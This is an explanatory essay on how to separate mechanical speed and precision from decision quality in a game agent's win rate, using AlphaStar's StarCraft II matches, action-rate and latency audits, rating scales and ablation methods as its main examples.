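# Separating mechanical from strategic contributions to a game agent's win rate

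## What a win rate hides: the background

AlphaStar is a program that DeepMind, Google's AI company, built to play StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, put up buildings and direct armies without taking turns. In December 2018 it beat two professional players by ten games to none. When DeepMind announced the result a month later, people who knew the game began to argue about why the program had won. It might have made better decisions than its opponents, or it might have made decisions no better than theirs but handled its units faster and more precisely than human hands can. The score is compatible with either explanation. The same doubt applies to any agent that plays in real time, because its win rate is a single number that depends on at least two different abilities.

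The first ten games took place in private, and the public learned of them only on 24 January 2019 (Newcomb, 2019, *Have Hope, Humanity*). *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) dates the first five to 12 December, against Dario Wünsch (TLO), and the other five to 19 December, against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). StarCraft II has three "races", or sides with different units and buildings, and every game set Protoss against Protoss on the same map. MaNa specialised in Protoss, but TLO was a Zerg professional. The human faced a different agent from the same training run in each game, so neither player could learn one opponent's habits. MaNa won an eleventh game, played live on the day of the announcement, against a prototype with a narrower view of the map.

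DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the matches, suggested that the wins came from "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" and not from click rate, reaction time or the program's direct connection to the game. (Players call running the economy macro and controlling individual units micro.) Part of the evidence was that AlphaStar had issued fewer actions per minute, on average, than either professional. In a forum thread, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), one player asked for a count of effective actions instead, since the program had controlled Stalkers, a type of walking unit that shoots, in three places at once. Someone replying in the thread wanted to see the reverse, an AI with poor mechanics that still crushed humans by strategy. Young (2019), in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, objected to claims that made it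 sound as though the AI had played under human-like restrictions, not to the program itself or even to match conditions that favoured it.

After reviewing the replays, Korzekwa agreed with the critics that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but he thought the question was harder to answer definitively than many of them supposed. He also polled friends and colleagues, and the 20 usable respondents rated peak action rate and camera control as the two most important factors. These are the opinions of a small, self-selected group and are weak evidence about the games themselves.

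Not everyone thinks the distinction matters. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a survey of fairness in contests between humans and machines, cites the commentator Haomiao Huang, who replied to the critics that if the purpose of the research is to solve practical problems, an agent that finds a strategy to suit its own advantages is doing what its makers want. Korzekwa, however, reasoned that everyone already knows computers can do things faster than people, so the informative discovery would be a computer that decides better. Someone who only wants to win games can ignore the question, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer from the wins that a machine can plan, or that its skill will carry over to a task where speed matters little.

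The question predates AlphaStar and is still open. Weber (2011) pointed out in *APM is not everything in StarCraft* that programs can send orders to many units simultaneously, and that players who attend too closely to single units may fall behind in their economy. In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match between his company xAI's model Grok 5 and T1, the reigning world champions at the team game League of Legends. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, the AI would watch a monitor through a camera, with ordinary human eyesight, and would react and click no faster than a professional. As of April 2026 neither side had confirmed a date.

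### What a learned game agent is

In this field, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation of the game and returns an action. AlphaStar observed a list of units and buildings with their properties, such as position and remaining health, whereas a human sees a picture on a screen. Its action specified what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before observing again. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), the later technical account of the project, puts the number of possible choices at each step at roughly 10^26.

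An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. Researchers write it π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a given s, the history of what it has observed and done so far in the game. In a learned agent, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve the agent's play.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in two stages. The network first learned to imitate human players from replays, which are recordings of their games. It then improved by reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to better-than-expected results more probable. In the version that Vinyals and colleagues describe, the main reward came at the end of the game and was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Smaller signals kept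 the agent close to human openings and habits. The agent played against other agents, including copies of itself, an arrangement called self-play. Simple self-play can cycle, with agent A learning to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, so DeepMind trained the learner against a league of past and present agents.

Such a reward does not separate the sources of a win. If there are no draws, an agent's expected reward is its probability of winning, p, minus its probability of losing, which comes to 2p − 1 and so depends only on p. If one agent wins 70 per cent of its games with mediocre plans and flawless control of its units, and another wins 70 per cent with excellent plans and clumsy control, both have an expected reward of 0.4. Training pushes an agent towards whatever raises p, including fast, exact commands where those win battles, unless the designers prevent it. Scientific American's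 *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* put the worry in terms of "out-clicking" and "out-thinking", since in a game that rewards rapid clicks, a machine could beat people without making better decisions than they do.

### Execution and decision quality

Execution, or mechanical skill, is how quickly, often and precisely an agent can see the game and carry out its chosen actions. Decision quality, or strategic skill, is how good those actions are, given what the agent knows and can carry out.

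Any experienced StarCraft player knows that a badly damaged unit should usually step back so that a healthy one takes the next shot. Doing this for twenty units, each at the right instant, while a second fight goes on elsewhere, is a matter of execution. Decision quality concerns choices such as how many workers to build. During training, DeepMind saw its agents begin to build more workers than a base would normally hold in order to grow richer later. A player with slow hands could copy that choice, whether or not it is sound.

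The skills in a first-person shooter divide in a similar way. Aiming at a moving opponent and firing in time is execution, while choosing to wait where that opponent must cross open ground is a decision. The kind of execution that matters varies with the game. TechTerms, a computing dictionary, notes that accuracy is often more critical than speed in shooters.

The distinction between execution and decision quality is not the same as the one between micro and macro. Micro includes decisions, such as which enemy unit to shoot first. Macro also requires execution, as when a player must order thirty new units from the right buildings within a few seconds, where most of the difficulty is physical. DeepMind's description of AlphaStar as making better decisions in both macro and micro only makes sense if the two distinctions are kept separate.

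Whether a decision is good also depends on what the player is able to carry out. An attack that would be reckless for a player who can manage one fight at a time may be correct for an agent that can manage three. This is a large part of why mechanical and strategic skill are hard to separate.

### Speed, precision and view

The usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute (APM), where an action is a command such as selecting a unit or ordering an attack. Players inflate it, deliberately or from habit, by repeating commands that change nothing. Korzekwa played one match against the game's built-in AI normally and another with as many superfluous clicks as he could manage. His APM rose from 50 to 130, but he judged that the two matches had gone about equally well. Effective actions per minute (EPM) leaves out repeated or empty commands. Different tools may report different EPM figures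 because no agreed rule defines which commands count as effective.

Latency is the time between an event in the game and the moment the agent's response takes effect. It includes data transfer and the network's computation, and for AlphaStar also the wait the agent had chosen before its next observation. Designers often add latency on purpose. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent for the fighting game Blade & Soul whose decisions reached the game after an average delay of 230 milliseconds, matching the average reaction time of the game's professional players. A human-like delay alone does not make an agent play like a person. OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the game Dota 2, reacted in 200 milliseconds, yet Canaan and colleagues cite one AI researcher's observation that it interrupted spells and combined abilities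 in ways that looked impossible for people.

An action cap limits how many actions an agent may issue in a given time. The later version of AlphaStar could execute at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. This kind of cap limits an agent's average action rate more than its peak rate, because the agent can save up its allowance and use it in one burst. Action noise is random error that the experimenter adds to the timing, target or choice of an agent's actions, so that the agent sometimes misses, as a human player does. "Sticky actions", a related technique from research on Atari games, makes the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. Its inventors wanted to stop agents from memorising fixed sequences of moves, but Canaan and colleagues observe that it also works against inhuman reaction speeds.

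An agent may also see more at once than a human player can. A human StarCraft player views the map through a movable camera that shows only a small part of it in detail, and the "fog of war" hides whatever the player's own units can't see. In the December games, AlphaStar and its opponents were both subject to the fog, but AlphaStar didn't have to use the camera. It received everything visible to its side anywhere on the map. This saved attention, and also actions, since a human uses some just to look around. An agent may also get information about individual units more easily. OpenAI Five received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, while a person would have had to click on the units one by one to find these out.

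### Win rates and ratings

A win rate is the share of games an agent wins against a stated set of opponents, the opponent pool, under stated conditions. In December 2018, AlphaStar won all ten of its games, a win rate of 100 per cent, but its opponent pool was two people, one of them not playing his usual race, and every game was on the same map. Ten games is also a small sample, since an agent with a true win rate of 74 per cent would win ten independent games in a row about one time in twenty.

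Ratings place many players on one scale, including players who have never met. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the probability that one player beats another depends only on the gap d between their ratings:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating gap d of zero gives a win probability of 50 per cent, and a gap of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or 91 per cent. Plotted against d, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. The same change in rating therefore shifts the win probability by far more percentage points between equals than between a champion and a beginner.

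Work on AlphaStar includes two variants of Elo. Blizzard, the game's publisher, rates human players by MMR, or Match Making Rating, which resembles Elo but uses a bell curve with a wider spread. For their internal comparisons between agents, Vinyals and colleagues give an Elo formula with the constant e, about 2.72, in place of the standard 10, so a given rating gap implies a smaller advantage. The three formulas give win probabilities different enough to mislead anyone who reads one scale as another.

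| Rating gap | Standard Elo | Internal Elo as printed by Vinyals and colleagues | MMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| 200 | 76% | 62% | 64% |
| 400 | 91% | 73% | 76% |
| 800 | 99% | 88% | 92% |

Any rating of this kind assumes that players can be ranked in a single order of strength, which is not always true of StarCraft agents. In AlphaStar's training league, Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three agents beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. Nearly all of these involved "exploiters", agents that DeepMind had trained to find weaknesses in the others. Changing the pool of opponents can therefore change an agent's win rate and rating even when the agent stays the same.

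### Ablation and the other methods

Ablation means removing one component of a system and measuring how its performance changes. For game agents, the term covers two procedures that are easy to confuse. In a test-time ablation, researchers take an advantage away from a trained agent, which has no chance to adapt. In retraining under a constraint, they train a new agent with the limit in place, and it may learn a different way of playing. Vinyals and colleagues did both with the action cap. They imposed various caps on an agent that had finished learning from human replays, and they also trained separate agents under tighter and looser caps.

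Researchers can also measure how fast, how precisely and with how wide a view the agent plays. They can change the timing of its actions while keeping the decisions fixed, or keep the timing fixed while changing the decisions, for instance by making a reference player wait exactly as long as the tested agent before each move. They can stage handicapped matches, usually against humans, in which one side plays under an added limit. They can use recorded games to score individual decisions, or ask expert players what decided the outcome. Separate figures for execution and decision quality can't just be added together to give a win rate, so researchers who have both still need to work out how they combine.

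## Choosing a question that has an answer

"Did it win by speed or by strategy?" can mean at least four things. Someone might want to know how much worse the agent would perform without its mechanical advantage, or how strong an agent could become if it trained without that advantage. A player who hopes to copy the agent wants to know whether its decisions are better than its opponent's. Someone who has just watched a match wants to know what decided it. The answer can be "speed" to one of these questions and "strategy" to another, even for the same agent.

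### Four differences between win rates

Let w(m, d) be the probability that a player with execution level m and decision policy d wins against a fixed opponent pool. (This d is a policy, not the rating gap in the Elo formula.)

In the table, m and d are the current agent's execution and decision policy. The reference level m′ is its execution without the advantage, d′ is the policy a new agent learns by training at m′, and h is a human opponent's decision policy.

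| Question | Difference to estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| How far would this agent fall without its advantage? | w(m, d) − w(m′, d) | Test-time ablation |
| How strong could an agent trained without it become? | w(m, d) − w(m′, d′) | Retraining under the constraint |
| Are its decisions better than its opponent's? | w(m′, d) − w(m′, h) | Changing decisions while timing stays fixed; handicapped matches; scoring recorded decisions |
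| What decided this match? | w(m, d) − w(m′, d), starting from a position in the match, against that one opponent | Expert reading of the replay; playing on from the position |

Taking an advantage away from a trained agent and training a new agent without it are different tests. In a hypothetical example, an agent wins 90 per cent of its games. It wins 40 per cent when slowed to a human rate, but a new agent trained at that rate wins 75 per cent. Losing the speed advantage lowers the original agent's win rate by 50 percentage points, while an agent that has learned to play without it wins only 15 points less often than the original. A critic could correctly cite the first figure and a defender the second. The 35-point difference comes from learning to play differently, so a test-time ablation can't show that slow agents are bound to be weak.

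To compare decisions, the experimenter has to keep execution constant. If m′ is a human player's own level, w(m′, h) is that player's win rate against the pool, and the difficult part is getting the agent to play at m′. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) slowed the reference player instead. They trained a small program to play ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, by having it imitate a scripted teacher. They then added a copy of the teacher that had to wait for an answer from the program's server before each decision. The gap between the two teachers comes from the waiting. The gap between the waiting teacher and the program comes from their decisions and from a difference in input, since the teacher reads exact coordinates and the program reads a short description in words. Shin and colleagues found no measurable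 loss of accuracy from the change of input. They measured the share of shots that hit, not the win rate, but the subtraction works in the same way.

Pausing the game while the agent thinks is a simpler way to remove the effect of response time. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game-playing agents that handle both images and text, does this by default and also has a real-time version. The difference between the two scores would not measure how much slowness hurts the agent, because the real-time game keeps running while the model reasons, so the same budget of actions covers a longer stretch of play. *GameWorld* warns against comparing the two sets of results directly.

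A single match is the hardest case, because w is an average over many games and a match has one result. The prototype that lost to MaNa in the live game of January 2019 had to use a camera, and it may have lost because it no longer had the wide view of the earlier agents. But Korzekwa points out that it also had only half the training time of the agents that had beaten MaNa. It had trained for about as long as the agents that played TLO, which had lost 94 per cent of their training games against the stronger group. MaNa may also have used the five earlier games to find a weakness that all the agents shared. Korzekwa thought this less likely than the camera or the short training, but found it hard to dismiss. Because DeepMind had changed m and d together, the result does not separate their effects. An expert can point to the moment at which the game turned, but estimating the camera's effect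 would take many games played from that moment, with and without the camera.

### Compared with whom?

How much a mechanical advantage contributes to an agent's win rate depends on the level of execution the agent is reduced to when the advantage is removed. Suppose that an agent wins 90 per cent of its games against a pool of professionals, and that an experimenter slows it to each of four levels without retraining it. The numbers are invented.

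| Reference level m′ | Win rate at that level | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 85% | 5 |
| The opponents' own level | 65% | 25 |
| Typical human | 20% | 70 |
| None (the agent cannot act) | 0% | 90 |

The agent will seem to win by strategy if the reference is the best human, and by speed if it is a typical human. The opponents' own level is the natural choice for explaining why they lost. A typical human is a better reference for finding out whether ordinary players could use the agent's strategies. The last row is useless as a reference because a player who cannot act never wins, so the drop always equals the whole win rate.

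Atari research shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Researchers often score Atari agents on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and a human baseline is 100 per cent. The agent Rainbow has a median score of about 200 per cent across the games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records for 58 games on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400 per cent. These scores measure overall play, not execution alone, but a mechanical baseline can mislead in the same way. For StarCraft, Korzekwa considered both the fastest combat speed he could confidently credit to a professional, at most 400 to 450 actions per minute (APM), and the lowest peak combat speed with which he saw a professional win, 215 APM. A cap at the higher figure would allow an agent about twice as many actions in a fight as a cap at the lower one.

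A person's reaction time also varies from moment to moment. The designers of the Blade & Soul agent used the average for professionals, but human reaction times have a long tail of slow responses caused by lapses of attention. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) therefore describes simulated players whose delays come from a skewed distribution. Each player has a different mean delay, drawn from the range expected of real people. The reference level is then a population of possible opponents, and w is an average over that population.

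The exact response time chosen as the human reference sometimes makes little difference. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) describes an agent that played capture the flag, a team game. Average response times of up to 375 milliseconds did not affect its chance of winning, but at 448 milliseconds its win rate fell to 85 per cent. A researcher who used 200 milliseconds as the human reference would therefore have reached the same conclusion about this agent as one who used 300. It is worth testing several response times before debating which is right.

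### Five mechanical channels

So far m has stood for execution as a whole, but it has at least five parts: latency, action rate, precision, field of view and parallel control. Parallel control is the ability to direct several units, or fights in several places, at the same time. An experimenter can limit any of these parts without limiting the others. *At Human Speed* (2018), for example, treats reaction time and total actions per minute as separate human limitations. An agent that acts only 30 times a minute but responds within 50 milliseconds could still interrupt an opponent's spell at the last instant.

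One interface feature can also give a program several mechanical advantages at once. The 2017 paper *StarCraft II*, which introduced research tools for the game, describes a "raw" interface in which a program sees all visible units on the map without a camera and commands any of them by an identifying number, without selecting them first. This widens the program's view, removes the risk of a misplaced click and makes scattered units easier to control. The paper calls the interface "cheating" when programs are compared with humans.

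An action cap does little to limit parallel control. In the version of AlphaStar that Vinyals and colleagues describe, a single action could address any subset of the agent's units, while a human may need several clicks to select the same ones. Two players with equal APM can therefore differ a great deal in parallel control. Parallel control is also awkward to limit directly. According to *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025), designers who want realistic limits on attention and multitasking have to find suitable values for each game and decide which parts of the game the AI should attend to.

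Canaan and colleagues include mechanical differences in a list of seven dimensions of fairness between humans and machines. Input fairness means that both sides receive the same information in the same form. Output fairness means that they have the same actions available, with the same reaction speed, strength and precision. The remaining five are experience, or time spent playing; knowledge, such as access to opening books; computing power; psychology, including fear and fatigue; and common sense, such as knowing that coins are usually worth collecting. When people play each other, they generally treat input and output as matters of fairness and the rest as part of a player's skill.

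The five channels all belong to input and output. Experience, knowledge and common sense mainly affect d, so an agent that decides better than a human does not necessarily learn better. Some of AlphaStar's agents, for example, had 200 years of playing experience. Computing power can affect both sides of the division, since more computation may improve a decision but also delay it.

How much m matters depends on the game. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played, a person entered the board position and placed its stones. Canaan and colleagues doubt that a camera and a robotic arm would have made it a better player or the match fairer. They conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. Estimating w(m, d) − w(m′, d) is a more modest task because it requires only a stated change to an agent and a fixed pool.

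### Decisions taken at mechanical speed

Choosing which enemy unit to shoot is a decision, but a StarCraft player may have only a fraction of a second to make it. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, a paper on human movement, distinguishes choosing the best action for a goal from carrying out the chosen movement accurately and efficiently. On this view, the choice of target is part of decision quality, and the accuracy of the click is part of execution. The time taken to choose is part of latency.

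Pausing the game would help to separate the agent's speed from its judgement. If a human player would pick the same target as the agent during the pause, the agent's advantage lies in making that choice in time. If the human would still pick a worse target, the agent also has better judgement.

A former semi-professional StarCraft player, who had coached others and held a place in the game's top league, rejected this approach in an online discussion of Korzekwa's article. He argued that skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out quickly which actions to take. Professionals can click much faster than they usually do, as they show when they idly switch between groups of units, but in his view deciding what to do slows them down in a real fight. He said that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, would also crush a person at speed chess, and that the person's slow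 hands would not be the reason. He predicted that an AI with human-like control of a mouse would make largely the same "inhuman" plays. He also complained that critics could always find another unfairness, moving from action rate to precision and then to the view of the map.

Studies of human players partly support him. In *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool* (2013), Thompson, Blair and colleagues analysed one game from each of 3,360 StarCraft II players at seven skill levels. They measured the time between a player's arrival at a new view of the map and the first action there, which they thought probably reflected perception and decision-making. This delay was one of the two best predictors of level in four of their five comparisons between groups two levels apart. In the fifth, between the Diamond league and professionals, it ranked fourth, and APM was the better predictor in every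 run of the analysis. The sample included only 55 professionals, and an observational study can't show what makes players win. *Classic motor chunking theory fails to account for behavioural diversity and speed* also found that the average time per action fell as skill rose, but concluded that "motor chunking", the combining of practised movements into a single unit, did not adequately explain the players' speed.

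The objector is probably right that human speed involves a lot of thinking. That affects what to call the advantage, but an experimenter can still measure how many games the agent would win without it. Someone who wants to count fast thinking as skill can divide latency into time spent computing a choice and time spent delivering it, and limit only the delivery. His prediction about the mouse can be tested in this way. Another participant suggested a virtual mouse with momentum, which the AI would have to push around as an arm does. If the agent won about as often with this mouse as without it, that would be good evidence that its wins had not come from a mechanical advantage.

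Another commenter replied that the purpose of an APM limit is to make the measurement valid, not to make the game fair. Without a limit, speed is a confounding factor, another possible cause of the same result. David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar at DeepMind, made a similar argument in his 2020 master's thesis, which treats fairness as a proxy for studying the right problem. He wrote that chess without a clock becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, while chess with a microsecond for each player is mostly a problem of writing efficient code.

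Choi's example supports the reply, but it also shows that a limit partly determines which ability a game tests. No clock setting is neutral, so a researcher who chooses one has to say what it is meant to measure. A limit may also change which decisions are good, by ruling out strategies that are possible only because of speed.

Because the exact human level is hard to find, the commenters suggested setting the agent's mechanical abilities slightly below it. If the agent still wins, better decisions are the most likely explanation. A loss is harder to interpret, since the agent may have decided badly or just been too slow. The method also depends on setting every channel low enough. In December 2018, for example, AlphaStar had a low average APM but could still view the map without moving a camera.

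## Measuring the agent's speed, precision and view

Before removing an agent's mechanical advantage, a researcher needs to know what the advantage is and how large. The researcher must therefore measure how fast and how exactly the agent acted and compare the results with those of human players. StarCraft II makes this easier than most games do because it keeps a timestamped list of every action that affects play, as *Classic motor chunking theory fails to account for behavioural diversity and speed* explains. *Association between real-time strategy video game learning outcomes* names two Python libraries, sc2reader and PACAnalyzer, that extract information such as unit selections, hotkey presses, commands and camera movements from these replay files. A replay does not record when the agent received each observation, however, so measuring latency also requires a log from the agent's own program.

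Once the log is complete, the auditor removes commands that only repeat earlier ones, separates combat from the rest of the game, and compares the distributions of the two players' action rates, especially over short periods. A match average is a poor substitute because it can hide short bursts of activity. Suppose two players each issue 2,000 actions in ten minutes, an average of 200 APM. One keeps a steady pace. The other plays at 180 APM for nine and a half minutes and issues the remaining 290 actions in a single 30-second battle. That is a rate of 580 APM, almost three times the first player's.

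### AlphaStar's peaks and MaNa's

Similarly, AlphaStar was slower than MaNa by both average and peak APM in their second game, which Korzekwa examined in detail. AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270. Over five seconds, AlphaStar peaked at 495 APM and MaNa at 615.

MaNa and AlphaStar issued different kinds of commands at their peak speeds. MaNa's peaks came early in the game, when he flicked between two control groups (sets of units or buildings assigned to a key), one for his workers and one for his main building, mostly without giving them orders. Korzekwa guessed that he might have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar peaked near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game. It kept its army bunched together while moving into MaNa's base, concentrated its fire on the most vulnerable units, lifted others off the ground with a special ability, and sent a few orders to its own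 base.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* reports that in January 2019 DeepMind cited an average of around 280 APM for AlphaStar across its games against the two professionals. The company added that AlphaStar's actions might be more precise. The average is 100 APM higher than the figure for game 2, so even the average depends heavily on which games are included.

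To find out how fast people act in combat, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and collected 51 tournament replays. He used 15, leaving out files that were too old to open, some that duplicated a player or map, and others he didn't get to. For each player, he recorded the three highest five-second peaks in APM and two to four five-second stretches of combat. Professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, with a few much higher.

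In its five wins against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times. It sustained more than 500 APM for longer than five seconds six times. Its APM peaked near or above 500 in every game, and Korzekwa saw no wasted clicks or switching between control groups in these bursts.

He had several doubts about his own figures. He decided by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and he isn't an expert. His software left out camera movements and seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which could matter a great deal over five-second periods. The most awkward problem was that the fastest human bursts in combat all seemed to mix fighting with other tasks, such as ordering new units. In one example the champion Serral reached 600 APM over ten seconds, but about a third of those actions came from repeating the same production command, which a player can do by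 holding down a key. Because of these mixed bursts, he set the ceiling for professionals in combat at 400 to 450 APM. Such errors could obscure a gap as small as the one between 450 and 500 APM, so what AlphaStar did in its bursts is better evidence of an advantage than the rates alone.

Korzekwa concluded that the speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match. His counts are much better evidence that the advantage existed than that it affected the result. A replay shows that AlphaStar won a battle while acting at 495 APM, but not whether it would have won the same battle at 350, or whether earlier decisions had already put it ahead. An audit estimates the agent's execution m and a human reference level m′, but measuring the difference in win rate, w(m, d) − w(m′, d), requires playing games with the agent's execution reduced to m′.

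### Action caps and time windows

DeepMind tightened the limits, with TLO's help, for the version of AlphaStar that played on the public European servers later in 2019. DeepMind (2019) described the new limits as "the same kind of constraints that humans play under". Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, explained in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* that besides the cap of 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds, the agent had limits over longer periods to keep its average action rate reasonable.

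Twenty-two actions in five seconds is 264 actions per minute (APM). The APM that Vinyals and colleagues published for these games reaches far higher values. The table's 99.9th percentile is the rate that a player exceeded only 0.1 per cent of the time.

| Race played | Player | Average APM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 554 | 755 |
| Terran | Humans | 260 | 789 | 890 |
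| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 537 | 621 |
| Protoss | Humans | 234 | 907 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 823 | 1,192 |
| Zerg | Humans | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 |

Part of the explanation is probably that the cap and the game count actions differently. The cap ignores duplicates, and AlphaStar can choose to issue the same action several times. Vinyals and colleagues call the conversion between the agent's actions and the game's APM "non-trivial". The rate also depends on the length of the measuring period. An agent that uses all 22 actions in one second and then waits for four has a rate of 1,320 APM over that second and 264 over the five. Vinyals and colleagues do not state the period behind their maxima, so these can't safely be compared with Korzekwa's five-second peaks. In some replays from players who believed they had met AlphaStar online, Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 APM,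 none of them in combat.

AlphaStar's figures are lower than the human ones in every column, but the human maxima are a lenient standard. Liu (2021) calculates in *Rethinking of AlphaStar* that a program acting once per step can reach at most 1,344 APM, because StarCraft II advances 22.4 steps a second. The human Zerg maximum is three times that. The player was probably holding down a key, since Korzekwa notes that a computer can be set to repeat a key more than 100 times a second, or 6,000 times a minute. Such a peak depends more on the keyboard settings than on the player's skill.

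### Counting only the actions that did something

Liu recalculated the comparison with effective actions per minute (EPM), which StarCraft II reports alongside APM. He used the replays of the final Protoss agent, so the humans in his comparison are the opponents it met online. His APM averages differ slightly from the published ones.

| Average per game | AlphaStar | Human opponents |
|---|---|---|
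| APM | 200 | 247 |
| EPM | 182 | 154 |
| Share of actions that did not move the camera | 68% | 51% |
| Estimated EPM without camera moves | 124 | 78 |

The order of AlphaStar and its opponents reverses between the first row and the second because about 91 per cent of AlphaStar's actions were effective, against 62 per cent of its opponents'. At one moment in one game, the human was making 461 actions per minute (APM) and AlphaStar 221, but the human's effective actions per minute (EPM) were 48 and AlphaStar's were still 221.

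Excluding camera moves widens the gap. Human players often scroll by pushing the mouse against the edge of the screen, and each scroll counts as an action, whereas AlphaStar always jumped straight to a new place. Liu multiplied each side's EPM by the share of its actions that were not camera moves and concluded that AlphaStar issued 58 per cent more useful commands per minute than its opponents. This figure is less reliable than the EPM itself because it depends on camera moves making up the same share of effective actions as of all actions. If the game's EPM already leaves out some camera moves, the multiplication removes them twice.

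Even EPM measures only whether a command changed something, not whether the change was worth making. An order sending a unit the wrong way would count as effective.

### What human players do

Thompson and colleagues, who study skill, measured ordinary players on a much larger scale than Korzekwa could. They divided each of 3,360 games into perception-action cycles. A cycle begins when the player's view settles on a part of the map and ends when the view moves on, and it must include at least one action. Their program counted a view as settled, rather than scrolling, if the camera stayed within a small area for about 230 milliseconds. These cycles took up roughly 87 per cent of playing time.

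Players averaged 117 actions per minute (APM), with a standard deviation of 52. They went through about 18 cycles of looking and acting a minute, with about five actions in each. After moving to a new view, they took an average of 720 milliseconds to act. Players in the lowest league typically needed five seconds to finish a cycle, and professionals needed about half as long. The number of actions per cycle changed little with skill, so better players were faster mainly because they finished each cycle sooner.

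An auditor can measure the same cycles for an agent that has to move a camera. The December 2018 version of AlphaStar had no camera to move, so it had no cycles to measure. A comparison of APM alone would not show this difference.

The human baseline has to match the agent's race and skill level. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* points out that the delay between looking and acting depends on the race a player chooses, and the APM table above shows the same for action rates. A Zerg baseline would therefore understate a fast Protoss agent's speed advantage. The 117 APM figure comes from a sample made up almost entirely of amateurs. For professional play, *SC2EGSet* contains 17,895 replays of esports matches from 2016 to 2022. An auditor could use this much larger sample instead of Korzekwa's 15 replays, but someone would still have to decide which actions belong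 to combat.

### From an event to the agent's response

Oriol Vinyals and colleagues measured two parts of AlphaStar's latency. The first was data transfer and computation, which took about 110 milliseconds when the agent played in real time, though not during training. The second was the time the agent chose to wait before its next observation, which averaged 370 milliseconds and sometimes lasted several seconds. In an online question session, Vinyals's colleague David Silver explained that the agent first learned these waits from human replays and that reinforcement learning could then shorten or lengthen them.

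Neither figure is the agent's reaction time. If an enemy appears just before AlphaStar looks, the response arrives after about 110 milliseconds. If the enemy appears just after, AlphaStar first has to wait for its next observation. For an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment, and an agent that responds as soon as it sees it, the average latency is

L + μ/2 + σ²/(2μ)

where L is the processing delay, μ the average time between observations and σ the standard deviation of that time. The last term appears because an event is more likely to fall into a long wait than a short one. With L = 110 and μ = 370, perfectly regular waits would give an average latency of 295 milliseconds. If the waits varied so much that σ was also 370, the average would be 480.

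Average latency, like average APM, doesn't show the fastest responses. If AlphaStar's waits were all the same length, its latency would be spread evenly between 110 and 480 milliseconds, and about a third of its responses would take less than 230 milliseconds, the average reaction time of the Blade & Soul professionals. An auditor should therefore trigger the same kind of event many times and report the full distribution of latencies.

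Published delays are hard to compare because they cover different intervals. In January 2019, DeepMind reported a single average of 350 milliseconds between observation and action, but did not make clear in that statement whether it included the wait for the next observation. Thompson and colleagues measured a delay of 720 milliseconds, which starts after a player has moved to a new view and includes the time spent looking at it and deciding what to do. Comparing that figure with AlphaStar's 110 milliseconds would make the agent seem over six times as fast, but much of the difference comes from measuring different intervals.

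### Clicking with a mouse and naming a target

A person and a program can have the same APM but do very different work for each action. To pull a damaged unit out of a fight, a human has to move the mouse to the unit, click on it without selecting its neighbour, move to a safe place and click again. AlphaStar specifies the unit and gives the destination as coordinates, so the distance between the two adds no time.

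Liu describes a game in which a group of Zerglings, small and fast attackers, ran into AlphaStar's base to kill its workers. He thinks a sensible human would have retreated. AlphaStar fought back with the workers, withdrew the injured ones individually, and lost none. The units overlapped on the screen, so a human would have struggled to click on the right one. A human would also have had to move the mouse back and forth across the scene for every order. In a second attack, by more Zerglings, AlphaStar lost two workers and killed all the attackers. Liu chose these cases because they were extreme, so they show what the interface permits but not how often it mattered.

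AlphaStar chose locations from a grid of 256 by 256 points covering the whole map. This was less precise than a person using a mouse on the visible screen, and Vinyals put the precision at "probably about half a mid-sized unit". Outside the camera view, the grid was more precise than human control, since a person can only click on the small overview map. Vinyals also told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view, but according to the more detailed technical account, only certain actions, such as placing buildings, required the camera, and the agent could select its own units anywhere.

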